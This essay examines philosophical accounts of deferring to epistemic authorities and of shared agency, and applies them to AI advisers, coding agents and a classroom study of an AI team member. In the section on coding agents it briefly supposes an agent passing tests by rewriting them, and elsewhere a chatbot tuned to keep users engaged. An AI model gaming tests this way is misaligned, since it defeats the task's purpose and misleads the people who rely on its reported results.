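Jäger compares three accounts of what makes a source an authority for someone. On a subjective account, the person only has to believe that the source is in a much better position, even if the belief is false. On an objectivist account, the source must actually be in that position, whatever anyone believes. Jäger prefers to combine the two, so that a recognised authority is a source that a person correctly believes to be in a much better position.

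His fullest definition adds that authorities are there to help. A source is a recognised epistemic authority for someone, in a given domain, at a given time and for a given epistemic goal, if and only if that person correctly believes that the source is able and prepared to help them achieve that goal, and the source has this ability because of its substantially advanced position in that domain. The goal might be knowledge or understanding, and a source that is good for knowledge can be poor for understanding.

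Under this definition, authority also covers only one domain, so a virologist has none over a plumber on the subject of pipes. It can be lost, as when a doctor who used to give sensible advice recommends 4,000 pills a day. Because authority is a relation between two parties, a grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being much of an expert. An eminent specialist who can't or won't help a beginner is not an authority for that beginner.

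People also misjudge who is an authority. Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, distinguishes quacks, who falsely believe that they are competent, from charlatans, who believe or know that they are not. Neither counts as an authority on the combined definition, however many people trust them. These distinctions are of little use to a patient who cannot tell which kind of doctor they are seeing.

### The track-record argument

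Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) gives the most discussed answer to what a person should do with their own reasons once they have found an authority. Zagzebski holds that the authority's belief is a reason for the person to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces their other reasons rather than adding to them, a replacement known as preemption. The person need not forget their earlier reasons, but they stop using them to support the belief. In a passage that Jennifer Lackey quotes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Zagzebski calls authority "a normative power that generates reasons for others".

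The total evidence view is the main rival. On this view, an authority's verdict is one reason among others, perhaps a very strong one, and a person should weigh it together with everything else they know.

Zagzebski's central argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who developed it for practical and political authority. If I always endorse the authority's judgment, Raz wrote, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". Step by step, the argument goes roughly like this:

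1. On questions of a certain kind, the authority is right more often than the layperson.
2. A layperson who adopts the authority's answer every time will be right exactly as often as the authority.
3. A layperson whose own reasons make a difference will sometimes end up with another answer.
4. In those cases, the authority's answer is more likely to be right.
5. So the layperson does best by not letting their own reasons make a difference.

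The first premise follows from what an authority is, and the second from arithmetic. Lackey disputes a version of the third. According to Hexsel, she objects that a layperson could give their own evidence some weight and still always side with the authority, because the authority's word carries so much more. Hexsel replies that this holds for plain belief but not for credences, since evidence with any weight should change a credence a little.

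Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. An authority can be better than a layperson on average but worse in some cases, and a layperson who could identify those cases would do better by not deferring in them.

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, offer a reason to think that laypeople usually can't improve on an authority's verdict by also weighing their own evidence. When I learn what an authority believes, I normally get good reason to think that the authority has evaluated my evidence better than I could. They call this an undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to stop relying on some evidence that gives no reason to think its conclusion is false. Learning that a thermometer is broken, for example, undercuts its reading. If they are right, the authority's verdict already takes proper account of the layperson's evidence, and counting that evidence again could only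 make the layperson's judgment worse.

### Seventy per cent and ninety per cent

A numerical example shows what the argument gets right. Suppose a doctor must choose between two diagnoses for each of 1,000 patients. The doctor alone is right 70 per cent of the time, and an AI adviser is right 90 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the adviser is wrong.

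| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 630 patients | 70 patients |
| Doctor wrong | 270 patients | 30 patients |

The doctor and the adviser disagree about 340 patients, and the adviser is right about 270 of them (79 per cent). They agree about the other 660, and they are right about 630 of them (95 per cent).

A doctor who preempts, replacing her own judgment with the adviser's, diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients correctly. A doctor who weighs both opinions correctly makes the same 1,000 diagnoses, because whenever she and the adviser disagree, the adviser is more likely to be right (79 per cent against 21).

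The preempting doctor is 90 per cent confident about every patient, while the weighing doctor is 95 per cent confident after agreeing with the adviser and 79 per cent confident after disagreeing. (Both follow the formal rule for experts if the two diseases are equally common, since either doctor would be 90 per cent confident after learning only the adviser's verdict.) If the treatment is risky and neither doctor will start it at less than 85 per cent confidence, the preempting doctor still treats everyone. The weighing doctor treats 660 patients and orders another test for the other 340, which could catch 70 of the adviser's 100 mistakes.

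This benefit depends on how much the doctor's errors overlap with the adviser's. Suppose instead that the doctor is wrong about every patient the adviser gets wrong, perhaps because those cases are hard for anyone. Then they agree about 800 patients and are right about 700 of them, or 87.5 per cent, while the adviser is right in every disagreement. Agreement should then make the doctor slightly less confident in the answer than the adviser's record alone would. Few people who use an AI adviser know how much its errors overlap with their own.

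Lackey's other challenge, again as Hexsel reports it, is that a layperson could do better than always copying the authority by following it except when they know, or are sure, that it is wrong. Suppose the doctor feels sure about 100 of the 1,000 patients, and the adviser is right about 90 per cent of these, as it is of the rest. The doctor uses their own diagnosis for these 100 and the adviser's for the other 900, of which 810 are right. If the doctor is right about 99 of the 100, the total is 909 correct diagnoses, or 90.9 per cent, compared with 900 from always copying the adviser. If the doctor is right about only 80, the total is 890, or 89 per cent.

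The doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but 80 per cent when sure, is good at spotting the easier cases. They would notice that their confident diagnoses are usually right, and each success would encourage them to override the adviser again. But they would still lose ten patients in every thousand by doing so. To see this, they would have to compare their results with the adviser's on those same patients, which is much harder to do from memory.

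Hexsel replies to Lackey that laypeople are often sure of things that are false, and that their certainty that an expert is wrong often comes from not knowing the subject. Hexsel also considers a rule that laypeople override an authority only when they know it is wrong, and thinks they are seldom in a position to know this.

The example assumes that the adviser is equally accurate for all patients. If the doctor picks the 100 patients because each has a symptom that nobody entered, the adviser might be right about only 60 of them, and a doctor who is right about 80 gets 20 more right by overriding the adviser. Keeping one's own reasons therefore helps only if one knows when they are good, and having a fact that the adviser lacked is a better sign that they are good than feeling certain.

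### Replies to preemption

Jäger's first objection to preemption is that authorities are not omniscient, so they may not always have considered a layperson's reasons. Bocheński had done careful calculations, and his story suggests that the instructor had not taken them into account. Sometimes the layperson's reasons are even better than the authority's, and the layperson knows it.

Constantin and Grundmann's preemptionism allows for some of this. In the version Hexsel defends, an authority's opinion sets aside only evidence that belongs to the authority's domain, and only if the layperson has no reason to believe that the authority ignored it. In an example Constantin and Grundmann discuss, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks on a clear evening and sees nothing. They say that the layperson may trust their eyes, because looking is at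 least as good a method as the astronomer's, so the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain. Jäger finds this odd, because the layperson would have used the same method if they had seen the comet, and the astronomer would then have lost authority over the question despite being right. This does seem a strange thing to say about authority, but in practice both sides tell the layperson to believe that no comet is visible.

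In *Three Types of Belief on Authority*, Katherine Dormandy argues that preemption is not the best way to reach the truth in some common situations. Her objection starts from cases of agreement. Jäger sets out an argument that Dormandy published in 2018. Let a be the fact that an authority believes p, and let r be a good reason of my own for p. Dormandy claims that p is more probable given both a and r than given a alone, provided that a and r are consistent and logically independent and neither makes the other less probable. If so, a preemptor who discards r has weaker support for p than they could have had.

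The example with independent errors supports Dormandy, since the doctor's agreement raised the probability from 90 to 95 per cent. But the conditions Jäger lists are too weak. The example with overlapping errors also meets them if we treat the doctor's opinion as r, and there agreement lowered the probability. Once we know the authority's opinion, r raises the probability of p exactly when r is still more likely to turn up if p is true than if it is false.

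Preemptionists make a related complaint, that someone who adds a reason r for believing p to the authority's verdict counts r twice if the authority already used it. Jäger answers that "the authority believes p partly because of r" is a different reason from r itself, so the two could support p together. But being different doesn't guarantee that they provide separate support, just as reading two displays wired to one thermometer gives only one measurement.

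Jäger and Dormandy also object that preemption makes people detach their beliefs from good reasons. A doctor who rightly suspected endocarditis because of the murmur would have to stop basing the belief on it after learning that the adviser agreed, which looks like a step backwards. Zagzebski can reply that the doctor can still fall back on the murmur if the adviser turns out to be faulty, since replacing a reason doesn't require ignoring it. Jäger doubts that people can keep what they regard as a good reason in mind without using it.

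Lackey rejects preemption altogether. She wants laypeople to treat experts as advisers rather than authorities. An adviser, in her sense, supplies evidence and guidance that the listener then has to weigh. One of her arguments is that people raised among terrorists or white supremacists would sincerely judge their leaders more likely than themselves to be right, and under preemption they would then have to set aside any doubts. Jäger replies that such leaders don't count as authorities if authority is defined as requiring real superiority. He admits that this doesn't help with the practical problem that people often pick the wrong authorities.

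Lackey also objects that preemption fails with what she calls predatory experts, such as a doctor who assures a patient that an abusive examination is standard practice. Preemption seems to require the patient to believe him. Hexsel answers that preemption applies only when someone finds out what an authority really thinks. Because the doctor is lying, the patient hasn't learned what he thinks, and if the abuse has already begun, the patient has strong reason to doubt him. This reply may well save the principle, but it also means that preemption is safe only for people who can tell what an authority believes from what the authority finds it useful to tell them.

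Arnon Keren defends preemption by appealing to trust rather than track records. He argues that people who tell us something invite our trust, and that trusting them means relaxing our precautions against being misled. Anyone who keeps checking the claim against their own reasons is still taking those precautions. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so we can relax our precautions without abandoning them.

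Jäger's own alternative makes understanding the goal. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) contrasts a "Hobbesian" authority, to whose verdict we submit, with a "Socratic" one, who helps us see how much our own reasons are worth. Good teachers want pupils to see where they went wrong, which pupils can't do if they drop their own reasons and copy the answer. This doesn't refute the track-record argument for anyone who wants only the right answer. A patient may well want only that, but the patient's doctor needs to understand the diagnosis because other patients will have murmurs too. Jäger accepts that preemption can be appropriate when the layperson is clueless and the authority very reliable.

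### Can an AI system be an authority?

All of these philosophers had human authorities in mind. Rico Hauswald has argued that AI systems can be epistemic authorities too. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out the argument that Hauswald had to answer. An authority in a domain knows or understands much more about it than a novice does. According to the argument, language models cannot be authorities because they lack the beliefs or similar mental states that knowing and understanding require.

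Hauswald notes that people's dealings with language models resemble novices' dealings with human authorities in several ways. One can then deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or revise the definition of authority, as Hauswald does. On his account, deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to justify believing what they suggest. This is justified to the extent that the outputs are reliably connected with the truth.

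One of Moti Mizrahi's two objections is that language models are "bullshit machines" and so deserve no epistemic respect. He uses "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without regard for whether it is true. Hauswald responded in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The title points to a weakness in Mizrahi's objection. A barometer has no regard for the truth either, but sailors are right to rely on it. If a model's indifference to truth makes its answers unreliable, this will show in its error rate, and if that rate is low, the indifference seems to matter much less.

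Mizrahi's other objection is that language models cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, go further and argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This responsibility bears on reliability as well as blame. Whoever calibrated the barometer would have to answer for a bad one, and a company that sells a diagnostic program for one disease can similarly stand behind its results. It is less clear that anyone stands behind a particular answer from a general chatbot, especially one that comes with a warning to check it.

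In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities it requires. But they also argue that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. On this view, a patient should ask whether to trust the doctor and program together. That is a sensible question for the patient, but treating the pair as one agent doesn't settle what the doctor should do when the program's answer differs from their own.

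The track-record argument does not depend on whether the source understands anything. Its first premise is only that the source is right more often than the user on questions of a certain kind, which people can measure. If this is true of an AI system, the argument for copying that system is as good as the argument for copying a human specialist with the same record.

### Lange's default

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems may qualify as authorities and asks how their users should respond. He first considers AI preemptionism, the view that users should replace their own reasons with the output of a recognised artificial authority. He sees its appeal, since some systems in narrow domains are very accurate and don't get tired, but he thinks AI strengthens the familiar objections to preemption.

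Lange argues that a system with an excellent record can come to seem infallible, and that its users may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Systems that also choose what people see can keep them relying on a bad source of information without their noticing. A doctor who sets aside their own reasons in favor of an unexplained output gets no other reasons to replace them. Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, that help people notice when a human expert is failing. This is truer of a program that labels scans than of a current chatbot, which can hedge and give reasons on request, even if those aren't always the real reasons.

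Lange instead proposes a total evidence account, on which an AI's output adds to a user's reasons rather than replacing them. He turns this into a rule that the user defers unless any of four conditions holds, in which case the user withholds or revisits deference. Preemptionists already accept a counterpart to each condition.

| Lange's condition for withholding or revisiting deference | Counterpart among preemptionists |
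|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | Preemption covers only the authority's own domain |
| Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | A source that gives outrageous advice stops being an authority |
| A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees | Thomas Grundmann lets laypeople reject a claim because other authorities dispute it |
| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | Constantin and Grundmann keep evidence in play if there is reason to think the authority ignored it |

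Lange's rule gives users more room to use their own judgment than Zagzebski's unrestricted thesis does, mostly through the last condition, but it recommends almost the same conduct as Constantin and Grundmann's limited preemption. In the example of the 1,000 patients, if none of the four conditions holds, a doctor who follows Lange's rule and a doctor who preempts both record the adviser's diagnosis for every patient.

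Lange's rule and preemption could still differ in how confident they leave doctors. By Lange's definition, the doctor adds the system's output to their own reasons, so agreement would make them more confident and disagreement less (if the doctor's and system's errors are independent). But disagreement alone is not among his four conditions, so his rule does not require the doctor to look again at the 340 patients among whom most of the adviser's mistakes occur. If it required users to seek another test or opinion whenever they disagreed with the system and the stakes were high, it would differ from preemption in a way that patients might notice.

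The condition about unconsidered reasons matters most, and it is difficult to apply. The bruising is a clear case because the doctor knows that nobody entered it. But users of an opaque system often can't tell what influenced its output. If any reason the system might have missed is enough to justify an override, users can override any answer they dislike, and they may end up like the doctor who was right 80 per cent of the time when sure. If users need solid evidence that the system missed something, they will seldom have it and will mostly copy the system's answers.

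To get around this, Lange suggests giving the system the missing reason and asking for an updated assessment. This treats the system as an analyst, and it is much easier with a chatbot than with a textbook or a busy specialist. It helps only if the answer changes because of the bruising and not because the user pushed back.

Lange also claims that his account protects human skill, because users must stay alert for the four conditions. It does require alertness, but it gives users little practice at diagnosis. How often people follow AI advice when they shouldn't is an empirical question, but a doctor needs to have worked through many cases unaided to see that a murmur doesn't fit leukaemia, and a rule that usually ends in deference gives doctors little reason to do so.

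## Partnership: what working together requires

A doctor who weighs their own reasons against an AI system's output can still be working alone, using the system as a good source. In a partnership, the doctor and the system would be doing something together, and philosophers disagree about what that takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from John Searle that shows the difficulty. Rain starts in a park, and everyone runs to the shelter in the middle. On another day, dancers make exactly the same movements there as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together. Since the movements are the same, Searle concluded that the difference must lie in what the people intend.

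### Bratman's painters

In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman set out what two people must intend in order to cooperate. He started from three features of cooperation: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support (Hoffman, 2003, *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*).

Two people painting a house can meet all of these requirements. If you start on the front, I start on the back, and you count on me to do so. Each of us cares about painting the whole house together, not just about finishing a wall. If you run out of paint, I bring you some.

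Bratman then worked out which intentions would produce this behaviour. Roughly, you and I cooperate in painting the house when:

1. Each of us intends that we paint the house.
2. Each of us intends that we do so because of both our intentions, and by way of detailed plans that mesh, meaning that we could carry out both plans at once.
3. Each of us is willing to help the other with their part.
4. Each of us knows all this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
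5. We paint the house by responding to each other's intentions and actions.

If I plan to paint the house green all over and you plan to paint it purple all over, our plans don't mesh, and we do not yet share an intention to paint it. Our plans don't have to be identical, since I may not care which brush you use, but we must be ready to resolve any conflict we find. Bratman also describes a gangster who intends that "we" go to New York together by locking you in the boot of his car. That isn't a shared intention either, because his plan leaves your intentions out. Two singers can perform a duet perfectly without fully cooperating, if neither would have helped the other past a missed note.

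The first condition has to describe the activity in what Bratman calls cooperatively neutral terms. Painting a house is neutral because two people could do it without cooperating. Hoffman finds this requirement somewhat superfluous, but without it the definition would be circular, explaining cooperation as what happens when people intend to cooperate.

On this account, a machine could be a partner only if it had something that functions as an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman holds that an intention is distinctive because it leads to planning the means and steps that would fulfil it. Software might fill this role in guiding behaviour without being conscious.

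Partners can also have different reasons for working together. Politicians from rival parties can pass a law together even when each finds the other's motives unacceptable. So it need not matter that the doctor wants a healthy patient and the company behind the chatbot wants a subscription. But if someone joins mainly to manipulate or control the other, the activity may no longer count as shared. A chatbot whose makers tuned it to keep people talking would come close to this limit.

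### What Gilbert's walkers owe each other

Margaret Gilbert thinks people who act together also owe each other something. People on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to one another without walking together. But if two people are walking together and one strides off without a word, the other has grounds for complaint, even though neither promised anything.

Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which begins only when each person has openly expressed readiness for it. As Bratman (2008) describes her view, each participant then has an obligation to the others to play their part, and a right to hold the others accountable for playing theirs. These obligations are not essentially moral. For example, a lookout who wanders off during a burglary breaks an obligation to the other burglar, even though it is wrong to help with a burglary.

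On Gilbert's view, nobody can leave a joint commitment without everyone's agreement. Some philosophers find this implausible, since people seem able to drop out of a shared walk. Abraham Roth suggests a weaker rule, under which each participant may change or abandon the plan when circumstances change, and the others must go along unless they think there has been a mistake.

Gilbert's account is the hardest for machines to satisfy. A user who closes a chatbot halfway through an answer hasn't let it down. A programmer may get angry at a coding agent that stops with the work half done, but any complaint worth making goes to the company that sells it. A system designed to ask before it drops a task, and to give a reason, would reproduce much of the behaviour that Roth describes, but the user would still have nobody in the conversation to hold to the commitment.

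### Automation as a team player

Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues approached the question as a problem for engineers. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004) sets out four requirements for people and machines that work together:

- **A basic compact.** The parties agree, often without saying so, to work towards a shared goal and to keep their coordination from breaking down. Someone who can no longer do their part has to warn the others.
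- **Predictability.** Each party can anticipate what the others will do.
- **Directability.** Each party can redirect the others when priorities change.
- **Common ground.** The parties share the knowledge and assumptions they need, and repair misunderstandings when they find them.

Later writers have returned to the idea of common ground. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) lists maintaining it as one of the competencies that collaboration requires. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) treats poor collaboration between people and AI as a problem of grounding and repair. It distinguishes between one-shot assistance, weak collaboration, and "grounded" collaboration.

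Most of these requirements concern conduct, which engineers can test. An autopilot meets part of the compact by sounding an alarm well before it hands back control, rather than disconnecting without warning, regardless of its internal workings. Klein and colleagues nonetheless doubted that machines could enter into a compact as fully as people do. They also saw that the requirements can conflict, because a machine that adapts more to its user may become harder for the user to predict.

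### Consultation, instruction, delegation and collaboration

People call almost anything they do with an AI system "collaboration". Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) complain in *Out of sync* that much of it is really consultation, delegation or instruction. The doctor with the feverish patient could use a system in any of these ways.

| Arrangement | What happens | The doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
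| Consultation | The user asks, the system answers, and the user decides | "What could explain a fever with a heart murmur?" |
| Instruction | The user specifies what to do and how, and corrects the result | "List these blood results by date and mark the abnormal ones" |
| Delegation | The user hands over a task, and the system works out how to do it | "Find the recent research on this infection and summarise it" |
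| Collaboration | Both work on the task, and each can change what the other does next | The doctor and the system revise a plan of tests, each raising problems with the other's suggestions |

Giving an AI an instruction can take many messages and look like a conversation between partners. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes people who use such exchanges to put into words something they know but have never had to spell out. They write a prompt, see how the output differs from what they meant, and improve the prompt. They may learn a good deal this way, but they do all the correcting. According to *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), collaboration requires both sides to share information and to take on different functions as needed to reach their common goal.

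A chess engine is the easiest case to classify. When a player loads a game they lost, the engine scores each position and shows the best continuation. If the player tries a different move, the engine shows how to refute it. The engine is directable, since the player can set up any position, and it plays far better than any human. But it has no representation of the player's goal, which might be to find an opening that a nervous club player can remember. The player and the engine therefore have no plans to mesh, so this is consultation. When the player plays against the engine, their plans are meant to conflict.

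A user can collaborate with a chatbot that answers questions, because the user can explain the purpose and object to the answer. If a doctor mentions a patient's bruising and then orders a blood culture because the chatbot's reply listed it as missing, they have collaborated briefly. Ten minutes is long enough, since people can cooperate on a three-minute duet. But the chatbot's commitment to the joint activity is weak. An ordinary chatbot does nothing more on the case until the doctor types again, and it will not ask the next morning whether the culture grew anything. Most exchanges also stop at the first answer, which makes them consultations rather than collaborations.

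A coding agent comes closer to having intentions in Bratman's sense. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a bug that stops people with accented names from logging in. The agent searches the code, drafts a plan, edits several files, runs the tests and returns the changes for review. This is delegation, and *Human-AI Collaboration* warns that people who delegate may just accept the output and disengage from how the system produced it.

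Now suppose that the programmer is replacing the whole login module. An agent that repairs the old module does what the programmer asked, but the work is useless. If the agent took account of the replacement and asked which version to repair, its plan and the programmer's would begin to mesh. An agent can also easily fail the conditions on support and commitment. If it gets a test to pass by rewriting the test, it satisfies the wording of the task but defeats its purpose. According to *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Bratman's later list of conditions requires that each party's intention depend on the other's continuing. An agent that keeps working after the programmer has abandoned the project does not meet that condition.

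The hardest case is an agent that takes the initiative over weeks. For example, an agent might help three people organise a conference, with access to their budget and messages. In the second week, it warns them, unprompted, that the venue will cost more than the budget allows. This looks like partnership. In the third week, the organisers decide to hold the event online. Wang and Lu (2025), in *Human Agent Framework*, argue that current systems treat collaboration as a sequence of tasks or conversations rather than as an activity whose goals and interpretations change. An agent that works this way might keep negotiating with venues. The software practitioners in *Bridging the Socio-Emotional Gap* (2026) similarly complained that AI systems do not maintain continuity or adapt as circumstances change.

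Initiative also makes an agent harder to predict, so its users need to be able to redirect it. Otherwise, they have delegated the work for six weeks and cannot take it back. Collaboration requires that users can change the agent's plans while it works and can revise their own in response to its warnings.

Published counts of "collaboration" don't always reflect these distinctions. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports that "human-led collaboration" dominates across about 250,000 real conversations, but a human-led conversation could also be a long instruction.

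### Unequal partners

None of the three accounts requires partners to be equally skilled. A junior nurse who knows much less than the surgeon can still participate fully in an operation, and may be the one who notices that the consent form names the other knee. The weaker partner needs something to contribute and enough understanding of the task to see when it is going wrong. Great skill is not enough to make a partner, as the chess engine example shows.

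Even an unreliable partner can be useful. *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (Yan, 2025) cites a study in which physics students discussed problems with AI "peers" that they knew might be wrong up to 40 per cent of the time. Their test scores rose by 10.5 percentage points. This is evidence about learning rather than partnership, but it shows that people can gain from talking to a system whose answers they have to check.

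Partners do not need an equal say. Reinecke, Earp and three colleagues note in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025) that some cooperative relationships work best when one side has more authority. The surgeon decides whether to operate, and the nurse's warning matters because it can change that decision. If the surgeon never listened to warnings, the surgeon would only be giving the nurse instructions. Similarly, Licklider's computer was a junior partner, and an AI system can still be a partner to a doctor who always makes the final diagnosis.

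A partner therefore needs some influence over the outcome but no veto. A person can keep the final decision in both partnership and oracle use, because a doctor who formally decides can still copy all of the AI's verdicts.

### Should anyone call it a teammate?

Critics of partnership language usually argue that AI systems lack something every real partner has, and that words such as "teammate" and "copilot" help companies sell software while obscuring who is responsible for it.

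Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023) that collaborators must have similar status, meaning comparable capacities for intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. They add that an AI "co-worker" will usually belong to the employer. It may have a lot of freedom in how it pursues its goals, but other people chose those goals, and their interests may differ from those of the person working beside it. Margaryan uses the same test of status in *AI is not an agent* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute that sorts talk about AI into three framings (competitor, collaborator and tool) and defends the tool framing because it leaves people in control of what AI is used for.

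The test of similar status seems too strict. A four-year-old and a parent can bake a cake together, though the child has far less moral responsibility than the parent. But the child does want the cake, and an AI system has no comparable stake in the result. Shah, in *Oil and Water* (2025), argues that people have real stakes in what they ask about, whereas for the machine "nothing hangs in the balance". Reinecke and Earp also assume that current systems lack interests, and ask how anyone could care for one or benefit it in return.

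Shah gives two other reasons why people and AI cannot be partners. One is that people refine their understanding over time, while AI systems produce instant, separate outputs. This described one-shot chatbots fairly, but it applies much less to an agent that works on a task for hours and revises its plan. Shah's other reason is that these systems process tokens and understand nothing. If so, they cannot share an understanding with anyone, though they might still respond to corrections and warn when two plans conflict.

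Shah and Margaryan object to the words themselves partly for practical reasons. Shah thinks talk of partnership will lead to misguided designs, unrealistic expectations and harmful uses. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long made a related case to designers. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he prefers the term "supertools" and wants responsibility to stay with people. Yan describes his approach as combining high levels of both automation and human control.

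If two pharmacists check a prescription and both miss a dangerous dose, both are accountable. If a pharmacist and an AI "teammate" miss it, responsibility falls on the pharmacist, the pharmacy and the company that made the system, because the system itself cannot be held accountable. Calling the AI a "teammate" suggests that the pharmacist can share the blame with it. Neither Shah nor Margaryan measures whether this misleads people.

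Defenders of partnership language reply that a system can do what partners do without being like them inside. Yan accepts that AI cannot be an "authentic" collaborator, because it lacks consciousness and cannot share mental states, but argues that it could be a functional one that takes turns, offers alternatives, adopts a role such as critic, and contributes to a shared objective. *Bridging the Socio-Emotional Gap* makes a similar argument about software engineering. The practitioners it describes value passion, shared commitment and trust in human colleagues, and it claims that AI can achieve similar results by technical means, such as keeping track of context and making its reasoning visible.

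This reply works for much of what Bratman and Klein require. If an agent reliably adjusts its plan to the programmer's, the programmer gets the benefit of meshing plans whether or not the agent has a mind. It doesn't work for Gilbert's obligations, because behaving like someone who owes a duty is different from owing one. The partner model requires only functional partnership. Anyone who calls a system a "partner" in this sense should still be able to say which person is accountable for its mistakes.

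### What researchers call a team

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a team. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) searched three databases for papers on human–AI teams published before April 2025. They found 53 with experiments that involved an AI, and analysed 54 studies from them.

Hughes and Habli quote a recent definition of human–AI teaming as a process in which people and AI systems act "as team members with unique and complementary capabilities" and work interdependently towards a common goal. The definition also requires changing roles, communication, shared intentions, shared awareness of the situation and trust. Hughes and Habli object that a researcher could not use it to tell a teammate from a tool, because recognising something that acts as a team member requires already knowing what a team member is.

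They therefore classified the studies with categories that psychologists had developed for human teams, such as who depends on whom, whether members could swap roles, who leads and how information flows. Five types covered most of the studies:

| Type | Studies | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI and the person take turns, and the person decides | Identifying dog breeds from photographs |
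| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles share the lead | A pilot, a photographer and an AI navigator on a reconnaissance flight |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI go back and forth because neither can finish alone | Preparing orders in a cooking game |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job | Scoring goals in a car-football game |
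| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job | Agreeing on answers in a quiz |

A strict reading of the definition would exclude 25 of the 54 studies. It would exclude the assistants because they are hard to distinguish from tools, and both kinds of "equanimity" team because their members' capabilities are not unique.

The definition's demand for unique capabilities looks like a fault, since two house painters with the same skills can work together. Its exclusion of AI assistants instead points to a problem with how researchers use the word "team". In those studies, a system typically offers a recommendation and a person accepts, rejects or adjusts it, which is consultation. A third of the experiments on human–AI "teams" are therefore about taking advice, and Hughes and Habli doubt that their findings apply to teams whose members share the lead.

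The classification has limits. The first author did the coding, and some of the human categories fitted awkwardly. "Colocated", for example, had to mean that the person and the AI were in the same room or environment. The search also missed papers that used other phrases, such as "human–autonomy teaming". But the problem with the definition does not depend on exact counts. Hughes and Habli point out that this problem also affects safety checks, regulation and legal liability, which all need to specify what system they cover and who is part of it.

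### Five weeks with Alex Ivy

Most studies of people working with AI in education last a single session, so they cannot show how a working relationship develops. Nixon and colleagues followed 17 teams of undergraduates in a course on learning analytics at a large American university. Forty-eight students let the researchers use their data. Each week, the teams discussed a problem by text chat for about ten minutes. An AI agent named Alex Ivy, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, took part as a member of every team.

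Alex Ivy spoke without being asked. Software monitored the chat, triggered a message when, for example, the group agreed too quickly or someone fell silent, and limited the agent to roughly 30 per cent of the turns. The researchers randomly assigned each team one of two versions. Nine teams had a Cognitive Agent, which asked what-if questions and raised overlooked points of view. The other eight had a Supportive Agent, which invited quiet students to speak and acknowledged contributions others had passed over. Neither version was supposed to supply solutions.

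The agent took initiative and kept its role from week to week, but it had no memory of individual students, so unlike a human partner, it could not build on what a student had told it the week before. After the first session, the researchers revised both versions in response to the instructor's feedback. They excluded the third of the five sessions from the main analysis because of a technical fault.

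Students expressed less agreement and used less social language when replying to the agent than when replying to one another. Their replies to the agent were more like processing information than chatting. From the first session on, they used somewhat more social language with the Supportive Agent, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

Students also rated the Supportive Agent as less helpful in every session. Some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Within teams, ratings were higher in sessions where the agent wrote more, while students' trust in AI before the course did not predict ratings. Nixon and colleagues call this calibration to the agent's behaviour, but it is calibration only to how much the agent wrote, and longer messages aren't necessarily more useful.

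The teams' view of their own collaboration changed more slowly. After each session, students reported whether members had combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the Supportive Agent gave lower ratings than those with the Cognitive Agent at first, but higher ratings by the end. When the researchers randomly reshuffled which teams had which agent 10,000 times, a pattern this strong appeared about 1.5 per cent of the time. The use of positive words in the students' spoken reflections followed a similar pattern. Students with the Supportive Agent also used more words such as "teammate", even though they found the agent less helpful.

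The Supportive Agent may not be the reason its teams gradually got better at including everyone. The teams that found their agent least helpful tended to improve the most (a correlation of 0.64), and Nixon and colleagues suggest that some may have bonded over putting up with it. With only 17 teams, they could not separate this from the effect of the agent's role. Every team also had an agent, so the study doesn't show how much the students would have improved by working together for five weeks without one.

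## Criteria that separate partnership from deference

As the students' talk of "teammates" suggests, what people call an AI system is a poor guide to how they work with it. The accounts of deference and shared activity suggest five better signs of a partnership:

1. The person's view changes with the quality of the reasons, and not merely because the AI has given an answer.
2. The AI's answer also changes with reasons, and not with pressure.
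3. The person can reopen the question, the goal and the options, and does so.
4. The person can defend the result in their own terms and answers for it.
5. The person stays able to notice the AI's errors.

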